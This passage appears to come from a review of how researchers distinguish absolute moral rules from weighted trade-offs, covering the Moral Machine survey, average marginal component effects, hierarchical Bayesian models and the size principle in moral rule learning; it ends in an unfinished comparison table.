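Researchers can start by varying the number of people saved over a wide range. This takes few questions, since twenty doublings raise the number from one to just over a million. Someone who refuses to kill one person to save ten but agrees to do it to save twenty has no absolute constraint, and gives the killing a weight between ten and twenty. If someone refuses every offer up to a hundred, their answers show only that any weight they use is above a hundred. *Non-trading, lexicographic and inconsistent behaviour in stated choice data* (Hess, Rose and Polak, 2010) describes the same one-sided bounds in travel surveys, where some people always choose the fastest route whatever it costs.

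They also warn that constant refusal has several causes. A person may have an extreme preference, may be bored and clicking the same answer, or may be protesting, like a driver who rejects every toll road however much time it saves. Researchers generally can't tell these apart without further information from the respondent. Very large offers don't solve the problem either, because they make the choice less realistic. A dilemma study could usefully include a case in which intervening saves five people and harms nobody, because a bored respondent who always chooses to do nothing will refuse that too.

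Comparing a risky choice with a certain one gives a stronger test. Suppose a person accepts a 1% risk that a human dies in order to save one pet for certain. If she multiplies constant weights by probabilities, she values a human at no more than 100 pets, so she should save 200 pets rather than one human when both outcomes are certain. If she saves the human instead, no constant weight explains both choices. She may follow a rule but disregard small risks, or she may give each additional pet less weight.

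Intermediate options test something else. Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022), in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, let people choose how many civilians to sacrifice to save soldiers. If a civilian's life has weight $\alpha$ and a soldier's has weight $1-\alpha$, sacrificing civilians is worthwhile when each one saves more than

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

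soldiers. At $\alpha=0.8$ the threshold is four. If it is worth sacrificing one civilian at a given rate, it is worth sacrificing all of them at that rate, so constant weights always lead to one extreme or the other. An absolute constraint leads to sacrificing nobody. A person who chooses to sacrifice some civilians but not all fits neither, though she does fit a weighted model in which each further civilian death counts for more.

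A third option can also show whether a threshold removes the constraint or merely outweighs it. In the case of the sixty people in danger, the two views lead to different choices only when the slower, harmless rescue is available. Without it, people who held either view would kill the bystander.

Varying several features at once lets researchers tell a rule from a large weight using smaller groups. Suppose a human has a weight of 6, a pet has a weight of 1, and obeying the traffic signal adds 2 to a group's total. If the signal is left out, one human outweighs five pets by 6 to 5, but if the human is crossing on red and the pets on green, the pets win by 7 to 6. Strict priority for humans saves the human in both cases. Kohli and Jedidi's theorem identifies the comparisons that matter most, in which one side has the smallest possible advantage on the top feature and the other has the advantage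 on every lesser feature. A survey that draws its features at random will produce few of these, so researchers must either include them deliberately or collect a very large number of answers.

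## The Moral Machine survey and what its average effects reveal

The Moral Machine, an online survey about self-driving cars, opened in June 2016. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions by visitors from 233 countries and territories. They summarised these decisions as nine average effects, one for each preference they wanted to measure.

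### How the survey worked

In every dilemma, the car's brakes had failed. It could stay on course or swerve, and either way it would kill one group of characters and spare another. Visitors answered the question "What should the self-driving car do?" by clicking one of the two outcomes. Each group had one to five members, chosen from twenty possible characters that included a baby in a stroller, a pregnant woman, a doctor, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat.

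Six of the nine preferences concern the characters: their species, number, age, sex, fitness and social status. Of the thirteen dilemmas in a session, two focused on each of these six features and one was entirely random. The other three preferences concern the situation, which the program set at random for each dilemma: which group would die if the car did nothing, whether one of the groups was riding in the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. There were about 26 million possible dilemmas, so hardly anyone saw the same one twice. In this format, called a *conjoint survey*, people choose between options whose several attributes vary at random, and the analyst then works out how much each attribute mattered.

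The 2.3 million visitors were volunteers. Most of those who filled in an optional questionnaire were men in their twenties or thirties who had been to college, and only 27% were women. Awad and colleagues reweighted the American answers to match the sex, age, income and education of the US population. The direction and order of the effects stayed the same, except for the small effect of being a passenger rather than a pedestrian. The sample's skew on those four traits therefore probably made little difference, but reweighting can't correct for traits nobody measured, such as the curiosity that led people to the site.

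### What visitors preferred

The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more characters over fewer, and the young over the old. The effect of age was 0.49, which means the probability of sparing the young group was 0.49 higher than that of sparing the old group. Since exactly one group survives, the two probabilities add up to 1, so visitors spared the young about 74.5% of the time and the old about 25.5%. The effect of species was about 0.58, so they spared humans about 79% of the time and pets about 21%. The effect of number fell between those of age and species. The preference for letting the car stay on course was the weakest of the nine.

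Awad and colleagues also compared single characters. Visitors were 15 percentage points more likely to spare a girl than an adult man or woman. Criminals ranked below dogs but above cats.

To show what such numbers might mean for policy, Awad and colleagues compared them with guidelines that a German ethics commission on automated driving issued in 2017. One rule gives human life top priority over animal life, and they describe it as in clear agreement with the survey. But the rule is a strict priority. If every visitor had followed it, the effect would have been 1, whereas about one decision in five went against it. Some of those decisions may have been slips or jokes, and others may have come from people who think a jaywalker has less claim to be saved than a dog crossing on a green light.

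The preferences also differed between countries. Awad and colleagues grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents by the similarity of their nine effects, which produced three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and its visitors showed a weaker preference for sparing the young and people of high status. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some territories with French ties. Its visitors favoured the young, women and the fit more strongly than visitors elsewhere did, and humans over pets less strongly. These comparisons are relative, because the researchers put all the effects on a common scale before grouping the countries. Visitors from a country can have a weak preference for humans by this standard and still spare them most of the time.

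### How to calculate an average marginal component effect

Each of the nine numbers is an *average marginal component effect*, or AMCE. Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto (2014) proposed this measure for political science surveys in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*. It is still among the most common quantities estimated in conjoint research in that field, according to *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026). In one example from the 2014 paper, 311 Americans chose between pairs of imaginary presidential candidates with random incomes, religions, ages and other traits.

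Suppose a researcher wants to know how being rich affects a candidate's chances. She takes a rich candidate with a certain age, religion and profession, facing a certain opponent, and finds the probability that people choose the rich candidate. Then she makes the candidate poor, keeps everything else the same, and subtracts the new probability from the old one. She repeats this for every combination of other attributes and opponents, and averages the differences, giving each combination a weight equal to its frequency. In symbols,

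$$\text{AMCE}(t_1,t_0)=\sum_{s,r}\mathbb{E}\big[Y_i(t_1,s,r)-Y_i(t_0,s,r)\big]\,p(s,r)$$

Here $t_1$ and $t_0$ are the two values of the attribute (rich and poor), $s$ stands for the candidate's other attributes, $r$ for the opponent, and $p(s,r)$ for the frequency of that combination. $Y_i$ is 1 if person $i$ would choose the candidate and 0 if not, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over people.

No survey could carry out this procedure literally, since eight attributes already give 186,624 possible candidates. Randomisation makes it unnecessary. If a program assigns income at random, rich and poor candidates have the same mix of other attributes and opponents on average, so the researcher can subtract one observed share from the other:

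$$\widehat{\text{AMCE}}=\text{share of rich candidates chosen}-\text{share of poor candidates chosen}$$

If the program excludes some combinations, such as a doctor who never went to college, she makes this comparison separately within groups where both values could occur, then averages the results.

The method assumes that a person's answer doesn't depend on earlier questions, that it doesn't depend on which option is on the left of the screen, and that the program assigns the attributes at random. Awad and colleagues tested all three assumptions by comparing early dilemmas with later ones, left with right, and the intended mix of characters with the actual one. Hainmueller and colleagues add that the margin of error must account for similarity among one person's answers. With 35.2 million observations, that margin is tiny in the Moral Machine, so chance cannot explain the effects, though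 self-selection still might.

An equally strong preference can produce a smaller effect in the candidate survey than in the Moral Machine. In the candidate survey, a rich candidate may face another rich one. A voter who always prefers the rich candidate, and faces rich and poor opponents equally often, will choose 75% of rich candidates and 25% of poor ones, which gives an AMCE of 0.5. In the Moral Machine's dilemmas about age, the young always face the old, so a visitor who always spares the young has an effect of 1.

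Hainmueller and colleagues see it as an advantage that the method works however people decide, whether they add up weights, follow a lexicographic order or do something else. Researchers can therefore estimate average marginal component effects (AMCEs) without knowing how people choose. For the same reason, a set of AMCEs isn't evidence that people decide by weighing, even though it looks very much like a set of weights.

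### How many people, and how strongly

An AMCE combines how many people hold a preference with how consistently they follow it. An effect of 0.58 for humans over pets could mean that 58% of people always spare the humans and the rest choose at random. It could also mean that everyone spares the humans 79% of the time, or that 79% always spare the humans and 21% always spare the pets.

Each session has two dilemmas about species, so these populations would produce different patterns in the data even though their AMCEs are identical. The table assumes that anyone who doesn't always choose the same way chooses independently each time.

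| Population | Spares humans twice | Spares each once | Spares pets twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58% always spare humans, 42% choose at random | 68.5% | 21% | 10.5% |
| Everyone spares humans 79% of the time | 62.4% | 33.2% | 4.4% |
| 79% always spare humans, 21% always spare pets | 79% | 0% | 21% |

The AMCE omits this information, while models of individual respondents use it. Even the full table would not show whether people follow rules or weigh trade-offs, because someone who spares each once may have weighed two different situations consistently.

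The average does set some limits. No individual's effect can exceed 1, so an average of 0.58, the survey's most famous result, requires at least 58% of visitors to lean towards humans (counting each visitor in proportion to the dilemmas they answered). The share who follow a strict rule of always sparing humans could be anywhere from zero to 79%. A larger share would push the average above 0.58 even if everyone else always spared pets.

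With weaker effects, even the direction of the majority's preference is uncertain. Suppose that 60% of visitors consider sex only to break ties, and then spare the men. Ties arise in 10% of scenarios. The other 40% always spare the women. In the untied scenarios the first group's choices have nothing to do with sex, so their own effect is 0.1 in favour of men, and the effect for the whole population is

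$$0.4\times 1-0.6\times 0.1=0.34$$

in favour of women. Most of these people would save a man rather than a woman if nothing else distinguished the two, yet the average points the other way.

Awad and colleagues looked for disagreement between groups of visitors by splitting the sample by age, sex, education, income, politics and religion. Both halves of every split leaned the same way on all nine features. Men and women, for example, both favoured sparing women. They concluded that individual variation was not essential information for policymakers. But this check can only detect disagreement that follows one of the six traits. If each half contained the same mixture of 60% and 40%, each would show the same effect of 0.34.

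### The dispute over majorities

Political scientists have argued at length about this property of the AMCE because they often want to know what most voters prefer. In *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?*, Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022) showed that an AMCE can point in the opposite direction from the majority's preference, even when every respondent is rational.

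Imai (2020) reproduces their example in *Discussion: Conjoint Controversy*. It has five voters and four candidates, a man and a woman from each of the two main American parties. All five voters follow a strict priority. Three put party first, ranking Republicans above Democrats, and prefer the man within each party. The other two put sex first, ranking women above men, and prefer the Democrat within each sex.

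If each candidate faces each of the other three, with all five voters choosing, the two men take part in three contests each and get 14 of a possible 30 votes. The two women get 16 of 30. The AMCE for men is therefore $14/30-16/30=-1/15$, a small disadvantage, although three of the five voters prefer a man to a woman of the same party. This happens because the two voters who put sex first choose by sex in every contest between a man and a woman, while the other three do so only when both candidates belong to the same party.

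Bansak, Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto, three of whom had introduced the AMCE, defended it by pointing out that it equals the average change in a candidate's vote share when one attribute changes, a quantity election researchers care about. Imai concluded that both sides are right about what the AMCE is and disagree only about whether it is useful.

The defence works for elections, because a candidate gains a vote from everyone whose choice the attribute changes and nothing from people who mildly prefer the attribute but vote on other grounds. It applies only partly to the Moral Machine. An AMCE of 0.49 for age predicts how often a randomly chosen visitor will want the young spared in a randomly generated crash. It doesn't measure how many people think that age should settle the matter, or that it should never count. Ganter (2021), in *Identification of Preferences in Forced-Choice Conjoint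 Experiments*, similarly distinguishes between using conjoint surveys to uncover what respondents prefer and using them to predict which option respondents will select.

Several researchers have since tried to recover information that the average hides. Abramson and colleagues proposed a way to bound the share of respondents who prefer a given feature. *Estimating and Using Individual Marginal Component Effects from Conjoint Experiments* proposes computing an effect for each respondent, with some changes to the usual survey design. Others report *marginal means*, as *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) does in a survey about AI regulation. A marginal mean is the share of cases in which people choose an option with a certain feature, such as the 74.5% for young characters. It is easier to read than an AMCE and better for comparing groups, but it still averages over people.

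The most ambitious attempt is by Acharya, Hainmueller and Xu (2026), in *Learning Preferences from Conjoint Data*. They train a neural network to predict each respondent's weights from traits such as age, party and ideology, and feed the weights into a logit choice rule. In one survey about political candidates, they estimated that 83% of respondents preferred women, even though the AMCE of a candidate's sex was close to zero.

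However, that number looks fragile. The guide to their software, sconjoint's *Example: Candidate Choice*, analyses the same survey and finds that only about 54% prefer women, which it describes as two opposing camps. Each of the 1,191 respondents made just three choices, too few to estimate how preferences are distributed, according to the software's diagnostic. Acharya and colleagues report that Bansak and his co-authors had warned that standard methods could not feasibly recover such shares. The model is also limited for studying moral rules, because it assumes that people add up weights and leaves out interactions between attributes unless the researcher includes them. Applying it to the Moral Machine could show more than the AMCE does about who prefers what, but the analysis would still assume that respondents were weighing attributes.

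### Changing the mix of scenarios

Go back to the population in which 60% spare men in ties and 40% always spare women. If the survey's program produced ties in 80% of scenarios instead of 10%, the effect would be

$$0.4\times 1-0.6\times 0.8=-0.08$$

and the same people would now appear to favour men. Nobody has changed their mind. A visitor who puts numbers first and uses age only to break ties would likewise have an age effect of 0.1 in the first survey and 0.8 in the second.

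Hainmueller and colleagues acknowledged this dependence. They saw an advantage in letting researchers choose which mix to average over, but warned that someone could choose the mix that produces the result they want. They advised making all combinations equally likely unless there was a strong reason not to. Imai advised nearly the reverse: "Do not use uniform distributions without justification!" He was drawing on his work with de la Cuesta and Egami, which favours mixes that resemble the real world, such as the mix of attributes among actual politicians.

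That solution is hard to apply to driverless cars. Awad and colleagues say it is extremely hard to estimate how often such dilemmas will arise, and drivers who have been through one may not have noticed it or survived it, so there is no real-world mix to copy. The age effect of 0.49 describes preferences in the scenarios that the Moral Machine's program generated, and a different program could have produced a noticeably different number from the same visitors.

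Averaging over the mix also hides *interactions*, in which the effect of one attribute depends on another. A visitor might spare pedestrians who are crossing legally but spare passengers when the pedestrians are jaywalking. Whether someone is on the road or in the car is crucial to this visitor, but if half of the pedestrians cross legally, the AMCE for pedestrians over passengers is zero. *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis* (2022) warns that researchers tend to read a precise estimate near zero as proof that an attribute doesn't matter, when it shows only that the effect is weak on average.

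Hainmueller and colleagues define a separate measure for such cases, the *average component interaction effect*, which is the difference between an attribute's AMCE at one value of a second attribute and its AMCE at another. For the visitor just described, being a pedestrian has an effect of 1 when crossing is legal and −1 when it isn't, so the interaction effect is 2, the largest possible.

Thresholds are also interactions. Someone who would have the car swerve into a person only if that saves at least three more people than it kills cares about swerving when the numbers are small and disregards it when they are large. Awad and colleagues report the effect of number separately for one, two, three and four additional characters, but these figures are also averages over people. Suppose visitors are split equally among thresholds of one, two, three and four extra people saved. As the number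 of extra people rises from one to four, the share who want the car to swerve rises from 25% to 50%, 75% and 100%. Every visitor has a sharp threshold, but the group's average rises gradually, as one would expect from noisy weighing.

### Adding an option to treat people equally

Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray objected in 2020 that the Moral Machine never let visitors say that a feature should not count. They asked people directly about eight of the nine features, leaving out species. For age, respondents could say that self-driving cars should kill children and save the elderly, kill the elderly and save children, or treat the lives of both equally. About 80% chose equal treatment. Equal treatment was also the most common answer to every other question except the one about whether to save more people or fewer.

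Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, answered that the wording favoured this result. The word "kill" appears in the first two options but not in the third, which could just as accurately have been worded to have the car "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". Bigman and Gray had tried a less positive wording in a second study, and on half of the questions the share choosing equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points. That is a large effect, but even a 27-point drop on the age question would have left a little over half of the respondents choosing equality.

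Awad and colleagues also argued that visitors to the Moral Machine could have ignored age, since every dilemma involved at least one other feature. If millions had done so, the effect of age would have vanished. This is correct, and it allows a rough comparison of the two studies. If 80% of visitors had ignored age and the other 20% had always spared the young, the effect would have been 0.2. It was actually 0.49, so no more than 51% can have ignored age. Either the visitors differed a good deal from Bigman and Gray's respondents, or many people who would choose equal treatment still take age into account when they have to pick someone. The latter isn't necessarily inconsistent, because a person can think that a car company should not program age into its cars and also that, if one of two people must die, the child's death would be sadder.

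To settle the matter, Awad and colleagues used unpublished data from a page that visitors could open after the thirteen dilemmas. It had nine sliders for setting how much each feature should count. The middle of the age slider, for instance, meant that young and old should count the same. In total, 585,531 people moved at least one slider. For species, number, age and obeying the traffic signal, the most common position was away from the middle, in line with the choices in the dilemmas. For sex, fitness, staying on course and sparing pedestrians over passengers, the most common position was the middle, which fits the weak effects of those features in the dilemmas. The sliders and the dilemmas clearly conflicted only on social status. Visitors had tended to spare high-status characters in the dilemmas, but they most often chose equality on the slider.

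The sliders are better evidence than the original choices, because they gave people a way to ask for equal treatment without loaded words. But each slider started at a rough estimate of the visitor's preference, based on the choices they had just made. Someone who had spared children several times found the age slider already set to favor the young, and had to move it to the middle to ask for equality. Awad and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with only the people who had moved the slider in question, and got similar results. This helps, but even those people may have moved it less than they would have from a neutral start.

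A request for equal treatment can express a constraint. The German commission, for example, prohibited any distinction based on personal features such as age. Suppose someone who accepts that rule is forced to choose between one child and one old man, with nothing else to distinguish them. They can spare the child, as long as age isn't the reason, and the obvious way to follow the rule is to pick at random. A logit model would then give age a weight of zero, just as it would for someone who didn't care about age.

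### Dilemmas the survey did not include

The Moral Machine left out some of the choices that best distinguish constraints from weights. Its largest trade was five lives for one, which is too small to tell an absolute constraint from a high threshold or a large weight. Every outcome was also certain, so researchers cannot use the survey to compare risky choices with certain ones.

The dilemmas also never required using a person as a means. The victims died because they were in the car's path or inside the car, and their deaths did nothing to save the others. All of the dilemmas therefore resembled the switch case rather than the footbridge. Only one feature, whether the car has to swerve, bears on how it kills, and its weak average effect is ambiguous. If 10% of visitors thought that a car must never swerve into anyone, and the other 90% ignored swerving, the effect would be 0.1. A slight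 reluctance to swerve, shared by everybody, would produce the same effect. Awad and colleagues mention "let the car always go onward" as a simple rule that visitors might have adopted.

The agent in these dilemmas was also a machine. Someone who would never run over one pedestrian to save two might not apply the same rule to a self-driving car's software, which has to do something when the brakes fail.

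Finally, visitors could not call both outcomes wrong, leave the decision to a coin toss or skip to the next dilemma. Anyone who objected to choosing had to pick an outcome anyway or leave the site. Awad and colleagues did not collect people's reasons for leaving, so if some left because they thought it wrong to rank lives, the survey lost the people whose refusals would have been most informative.

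## Bayesian models: moral principles as weights and as rules

Averaging the answers of millions of Moral Machine visitors cannot show what any one of them values, and a single visitor's thirteen answers are too few to show this on their own. Kim and colleagues tried to address both problems with a *hierarchical Bayesian model*, which treats each person as a member of a group and estimates everyone's individual weights together with the distribution of weights in the group.

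### From characters to individual weights

The model starts from a list of 24 numbers for each outcome, covering how many of each of the twenty characters would survive and circumstances such as how many are crossing on red. It uses a table of zeros and ones to convert this list into counts of 18 abstract features, such as the number of old people. Because characters share features, a visitor's choice about an old man is also evidence about how she would treat an old woman.

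The usual weighted sum and logit choice rule then give the probability that the visitor will make the car swerve. Kim and colleagues call the weights "moral principles", so a person's principle about doctors is the weight she gives to each doctor saved.

The hierarchical part is an assumption about where these numbers come from:

$$w_i \sim \text{Normal}(w^g, \Sigma^g)$$

Here $w_i$ is the list of 18 weights for person $i$, $w^g$ is the average list for the group, and $\Sigma^g$ is a covariance matrix. Its diagonal measures how much group members disagree about each feature, and its other entries measure how the weights vary together. Kim and colleagues expect a culture that values infants highly to value pregnant women highly too. If so, a person's answer to a dilemma about a baby is also some evidence of how she would treat a pregnant woman.

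As an illustration, they fitted the model to 1,287 choices made by 99 visitors from Denmark. They estimated the group's average weights and the covariances, and showed that three of the Danes had noticeably different weights from one another. But the model has more unknowns than there were choices, and each choice was only between two outcomes. The unknowns include 18 weights for each person, or 1,782 in total, plus 189 values for the group's averages and covariance matrix. The estimates for any one Dane must therefore depend heavily on the other Danes and on the bell-shaped distribution they assumed.

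### What the tests measured

To test whether the extra structure helped, Kim and colleagues took the first thirteen choices from each of 10,000 visitors who had completed a session. They drew samples of 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 of these visitors, fitted the model to each person's first eight choices, and used it to predict the other five.

Kim and colleagues compared the hierarchical model with three simpler models. The first two used the same weights for everyone, with the first weighting the twenty characters and the circumstances, and the second weighting the abstract features. The third estimated each person's weights separately, without using data from other people. As the samples grew to include more people, the hierarchical model and the first two became more accurate, but the third did not. Kim and colleagues attribute the hierarchical model's advantage over the second model to individual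 differences, and its advantage over the third to what people in a group have in common.

This is good evidence that people differ and that other people's answers help predict an individual's answers. It isn't evidence that anyone decides by adding up weights, because all four models add up weights.

The response times are more suggestive. Kim and colleagues used 22,451 judgments by 1,727 American visitors, leaving out any that took over two minutes. Visitors answered faster when the model's prediction was more certain, meaning that its predicted probability was further from one half. One would expect this if close totals make a choice difficult.

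However, a person following a rule would also answer quickly when the rule settles the matter and slowly when it doesn't. Adding pets to the side with fewer humans could distinguish the two explanations. It should slow down someone who weighs pets against humans, because the totals get closer, but not someone who decides as soon as she sees which side has more humans.

### Unusual people and the group average

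Every weight in this model is finite, so it can only approximate a strict priority for humans, and only when groups are as small as those in the Moral Machine. The group distribution makes this harder because it pulls the estimates of unusual people's weights towards the average. Suppose that visitors' weights for a human exceed their weights for a pet by 1.3 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. A person with the average difference would spare one human rather than one pet 79% of the time. If a new visitor faces this choice twice and spares the pet both times, the most probable difference for her is about 0.2, and the model predicts a 55% chance that she will spare the human next time. Even if she spares the pet thirteen times in a row, the model still predicts a 20% chance that she will spare the human next time.

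Pulling estimates towards the average is sensible for most people, because two answers could easily be accidents. It reduces errors overall, which helps to explain why the hierarchical model outperformed the one that treated individuals in isolation. But it most misrepresents people with extreme and consistent preferences, who are the people that matter in a search for absolute constraints. With eight or thirteen answers each, they cannot provide enough evidence to keep their estimates from being pulled towards the average.

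The shape of the distribution matters too. If 79% of visitors always spare humans and 21% always spare pets, a bell curve, which has one peak, can only approximate the two groups by spreading widely around a middle position that no one holds. A researcher could allow for several clusters, or for a separate class of people who follow a rule, but Kim and colleagues assumed a single group.

### Where the weights came from

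The framework comes from a theory of how children learn morality. Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, asked how a child who sees a few people make a few decisions could learn to trade off the interests of people she has never met. They proposed that she learns how much weight other people give to relationships, such as being family or belonging to the same group, and applies those weights to new individuals.

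In their model, a person cares about her own welfare and, to varying degrees, about everyone else's. Leaving aside personal feelings about particular individuals, the weight that person $i$ gives to person $j$ is

$$\alpha_{ij}=\sum_p w_i^p f^p(i,j)$$

where $f^p(i,j)$ is 1 if relationship $p$ holds between them and 0 if not. Suppose someone gives weights of 0.4 to family, 0.3 to her own group and 0.1 to people in general. Her sister belongs to all three categories and counts for 0.8, a fellow member of the group counts for 0.4, and a stranger counts for 0.1. She would help her sister rather than seven strangers, but nine strangers rather than her sister.

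Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues also assumed that each person's weights come from a bell-shaped distribution for the group. For simplicity, they left out correlations between weights, which Kim and colleagues later added. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested their theory only in simulations. In an artificial society of twenty people in two groups, a learner who mostly watched her family and her own group soon worked out their weights but remained very uncertain about the other group's.

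They left rules of the form "do not X" to future work, along with the possibility that people have several kinds of value and refuse to exchange one for another. They suggested that a learner who hears "Family comes first!" could take it to mean that family has the highest weight. That is weaker than what the words seem to mean, because the woman in the example gives family her highest weight and still puts nine strangers before her sister.

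### Learning what a rule covers

Other researchers have built Bayesian models in which the learner considers possible rules instead of possible weights. Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (2016), borrowed the central idea from research on how children learn words. Lopez, a co-author, explains it in the blog post *Learning Moral Rules* (2018). Three- and four-year-olds who hear an adult use a new word for one Dalmatian apply it to dogs in general, but those who hear it used for three Dalmatians apply it only to Dalmatians. Both meanings fit the examples, but three Dalmatians in a row would be a suspicious coincidence if the word meant "dog".

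This is the *size principle*. When several hypotheses fit the examples, the one that covers the fewest cases gains the most support, and its advantage grows with every example. If each example is a random draw from the cases that a hypothesis covers, the probability of seeing a particular set of $n$ examples is

$$P(\text{examples}\mid h)=\left(\frac{1}{\text{size}(h)}\right)^n$$

Suppose a child is learning a rule about toys. "Do not break toys" covers four acts. "Do not let toys get broken" covers those four plus four cases of standing by while someone else breaks a toy. Adults point out three violations, all of them acts of breaking a toy. The probability of these examples is $(1/4)^3=1/64$ under the narrow rule and $(1/8)^3=1/512$ under the wide one, so the evidence favours the narrow rule by 8 to 1. A child who initially thought the rules equally likely should now be 89% confident in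 the narrow one.

The narrow rule is close to a constraint, and the wide rule is close to a goal of having as few broken toys as possible. May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols’s Rational Rules*, explains how Nichols uses the size principle to argue that children can learn narrow rules rationally. Adults mostly tell children what the children themselves should and shouldn't do, so the examples fit the narrow rule. Nichols gives a similar account of why people distinguish intended harms from foreseen ones.

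The argument depends on how adults choose their examples. Lopez notes that the learner must expect the examples to be random and representative. If parents correct children mainly for what the children do, because that is what parents notice, the parents would give the same examples whether the rule was narrow or wide. A child who understood this would have no reason to prefer the narrow rule.

### Experiments on doing and allowing

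In experiments by Nichols and colleagues, people who saw a single violation, in which someone caused an outcome on purpose, inferred that the rule prohibited only causing that outcome, not allowing it. The size principle alone doesn't easily explain this, because one violation in the toy example favours the narrow rule by only 2 to 1. People seem to start with a bias towards rules about acts, which may or may not be innate.

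Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, argue that people could have learned this bias. Most rules people encounter are about acts, so they may have formed an *overhypothesis*, a general belief about what rules are like. In one experiment, participants learned either three rules against producing an outcome or three rules against allowing one, and then saw evidence about a new rule. Those who had learned the rules against allowing were more likely to think that the new rule also prohibited allowing. In a second experiment, three such rules had a stronger effect than one. In a third, people who had read about laws that punish accidents were more likely to think that a new rule covered accidents too.

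These experiments show that a little experience can shift the bias, but not that the bias came from experience, since people could also revise an inborn expectation.

Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, tested the size principle more precisely by asking whom a rule covers. They told 480 adults about an island with two invented peoples, the Hibbles and the Glerks. Participants then watched a video in which four members of one group were identified as breaking a rule by wearing, for example, a ribbon. They judged whether a ribbon-wearing member of the other group was breaking the rule too.

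When the four rule-breakers came from a people that made up 20% of the island, participants extended the rule to the other people 28% of the time. The figure rose to 39% when the rule-breakers' people made up half of the population and 48% when it made up 80%. The size principle predicts this direction, because four examples from a small minority would be a bigger coincidence if the rule applied to everyone. Among 120 children, seven- and eight-year-olds showed a similar pattern in their judgments, but five- and six-year-olds tended to apply the rule to everyone regardless of group size.

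The model fits the exact numbers much less well. For the 20% group, the evidence favours the narrow rule by $5^4$, or 625 to 1, so an unbiased learner would hardly ever extend it. Partington and colleagues suggest that people start with a prior in favour of rules that apply to everybody. This prior would have to favour the wide rule by about 240 to 1 to produce the 28%, but by only about 2 to 1 to produce the 48%, so no single prior shared by all participants could produce both. Either people give repeated examples less weight than they have in the formula, or the averages combine people who reason in different ways.

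### What a rule covers and when it gives way

A child can learn "do not lie" as a rule about her own lies without learning how strong the rule is or whether it is absolute. May points out that adults rarely spell out the exceptions to the rules they teach. He thinks people learn these exceptions partly from experience, for example by noticing that nobody gets punished for white lies.

The size principle offers little help here. Suppose an absolute rule forbids 100 kinds of lie, and a threshold rule forbids 99 of them but permits the one that would save a life. If all the examples are everyday lies, each one favours the threshold rule by 100 to 99, and even a hundred together favour it by less than 3 to 1. Ordinary corrections in childhood therefore provide almost no evidence about what to do in a catastrophe, and the little they provide counts against an absolute rule.

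In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) directly studied exceptions to a rule with much lower stakes, the rule against cutting in line. They analysed answers from 301 people about 25 reasons for cutting in line at a deli, a bathroom or an airport. For instance, a customer has dropped his spoon and wants another, or a traveller's flight leaves in twenty minutes. Participants judged whether cutting was acceptable. They also rated how much better or worse off cutting would make the person doing it and the people in line, and what would happen if everyone in that situation did the same.

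The share of people who accepted cutting in line varied by degrees from case to case. Awad, Levine and colleagues conclude that people weren't applying a simple rule such as "don't cut", which would have produced near-unanimous disapproval. Adding an exception for people who aren't asking for the line's main service didn't explain the judgments well enough either. Of all the ratings, the one about everyone doing the same correlated most strongly with the judgments. The researchers propose that people use rules for quick judgments, and decide when to override them by thinking about consequences and about what everyone could agree to.

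Their results show that people don't all follow one simple rule. Each person could still follow a different sharp rule, because sharp rules that vary between people, like sharp thresholds, can produce gradual averages.

Awad, Levine and colleagues also propose a way to represent such judgments in a computer. Unlike a weighted sum, it can express a rule that nothing outweighs. It extends a method for recording conditional preferences, such as preferring red wine to white if the meal includes meat. In their example, John never wants to let anyone cut in line at the airport, for security reasons. Elsewhere, he lets people cut if he is on time but not if he is late. Because the method records only the order of his preferences in each situation, not their strength, no benefit to the other traveller could justify an exception at the airport.

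### Learning from outcomes

In *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*, Maier, Cheung and Lieder (2025) studied how people come to rely on rules or on weighing. They ran four experiments with 2,328 people in total. Each participant faced thirteen realistic dilemmas between an option that followed a moral rule and one that broke the rule but seemed to have better consequences. After each choice, the participant read what happened. For half of the participants, following the rule always turned out well and breaking it always turned out badly, while for the other half it was the reverse.

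In the first experiment, participants whose rule-breaking turned out well chose it 52% of the time in the first dilemma and 68% in the last. In the other condition, this fell from 56% to 44%. Seeing rule-breaking succeed also made participants agree more with statements in favour of harming some people to help others. In the fourth experiment, the effect on participants who had learned about strategies carried over to a study that appeared to be unrelated and run by other researchers, which took place about two hours later on average.

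Maier and colleagues fitted several learning models to the choices. In one, people estimate how likely each strategy, following rules or weighing consequences, is to turn out well. In another, they learn only whether acting or not acting turns out well. In the second experiment, models of strategy learning best described 89% of the people who saw rule-breaking succeed, but only 28% of those who saw rule-following succeed. Most people in the rule-following group seemed to learn about action and inaction instead. Models without learning best described about 5% of people in each condition.

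Someone with absolute constraints should ignore such outcomes, but the 5% may understate how many people have them, because the dilemmas involved many different rules. A person who would never kill might well become more willing to quit a job or tell a lie after seeing it work out.

Spiteri, Maier and Lieder (2026), in *A computational theory of learning moral weights*, apply the same idea to weights. In their model, when considering someone's welfare leads to better results than people expected, they give it more weight afterwards. They simulated societies with markets, which reward cooperation with strangers, and societies without them, which reward exploitation. The simulations reproduced differences between small-scale societies in how much people share in an economic game, and between 188 Italian municipalities in how often people return lost letters. The model may explain how weights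 change, but data on whole societies cannot show whether individuals have weights or rules.

### Comparing rules and weights on the same choices

These approaches rely on quite different data, and only one of them can represent a rule that no benefit outweighs.

| Work | Data | Can it represent a rule that nothing outweighs? |
|---|---|---|
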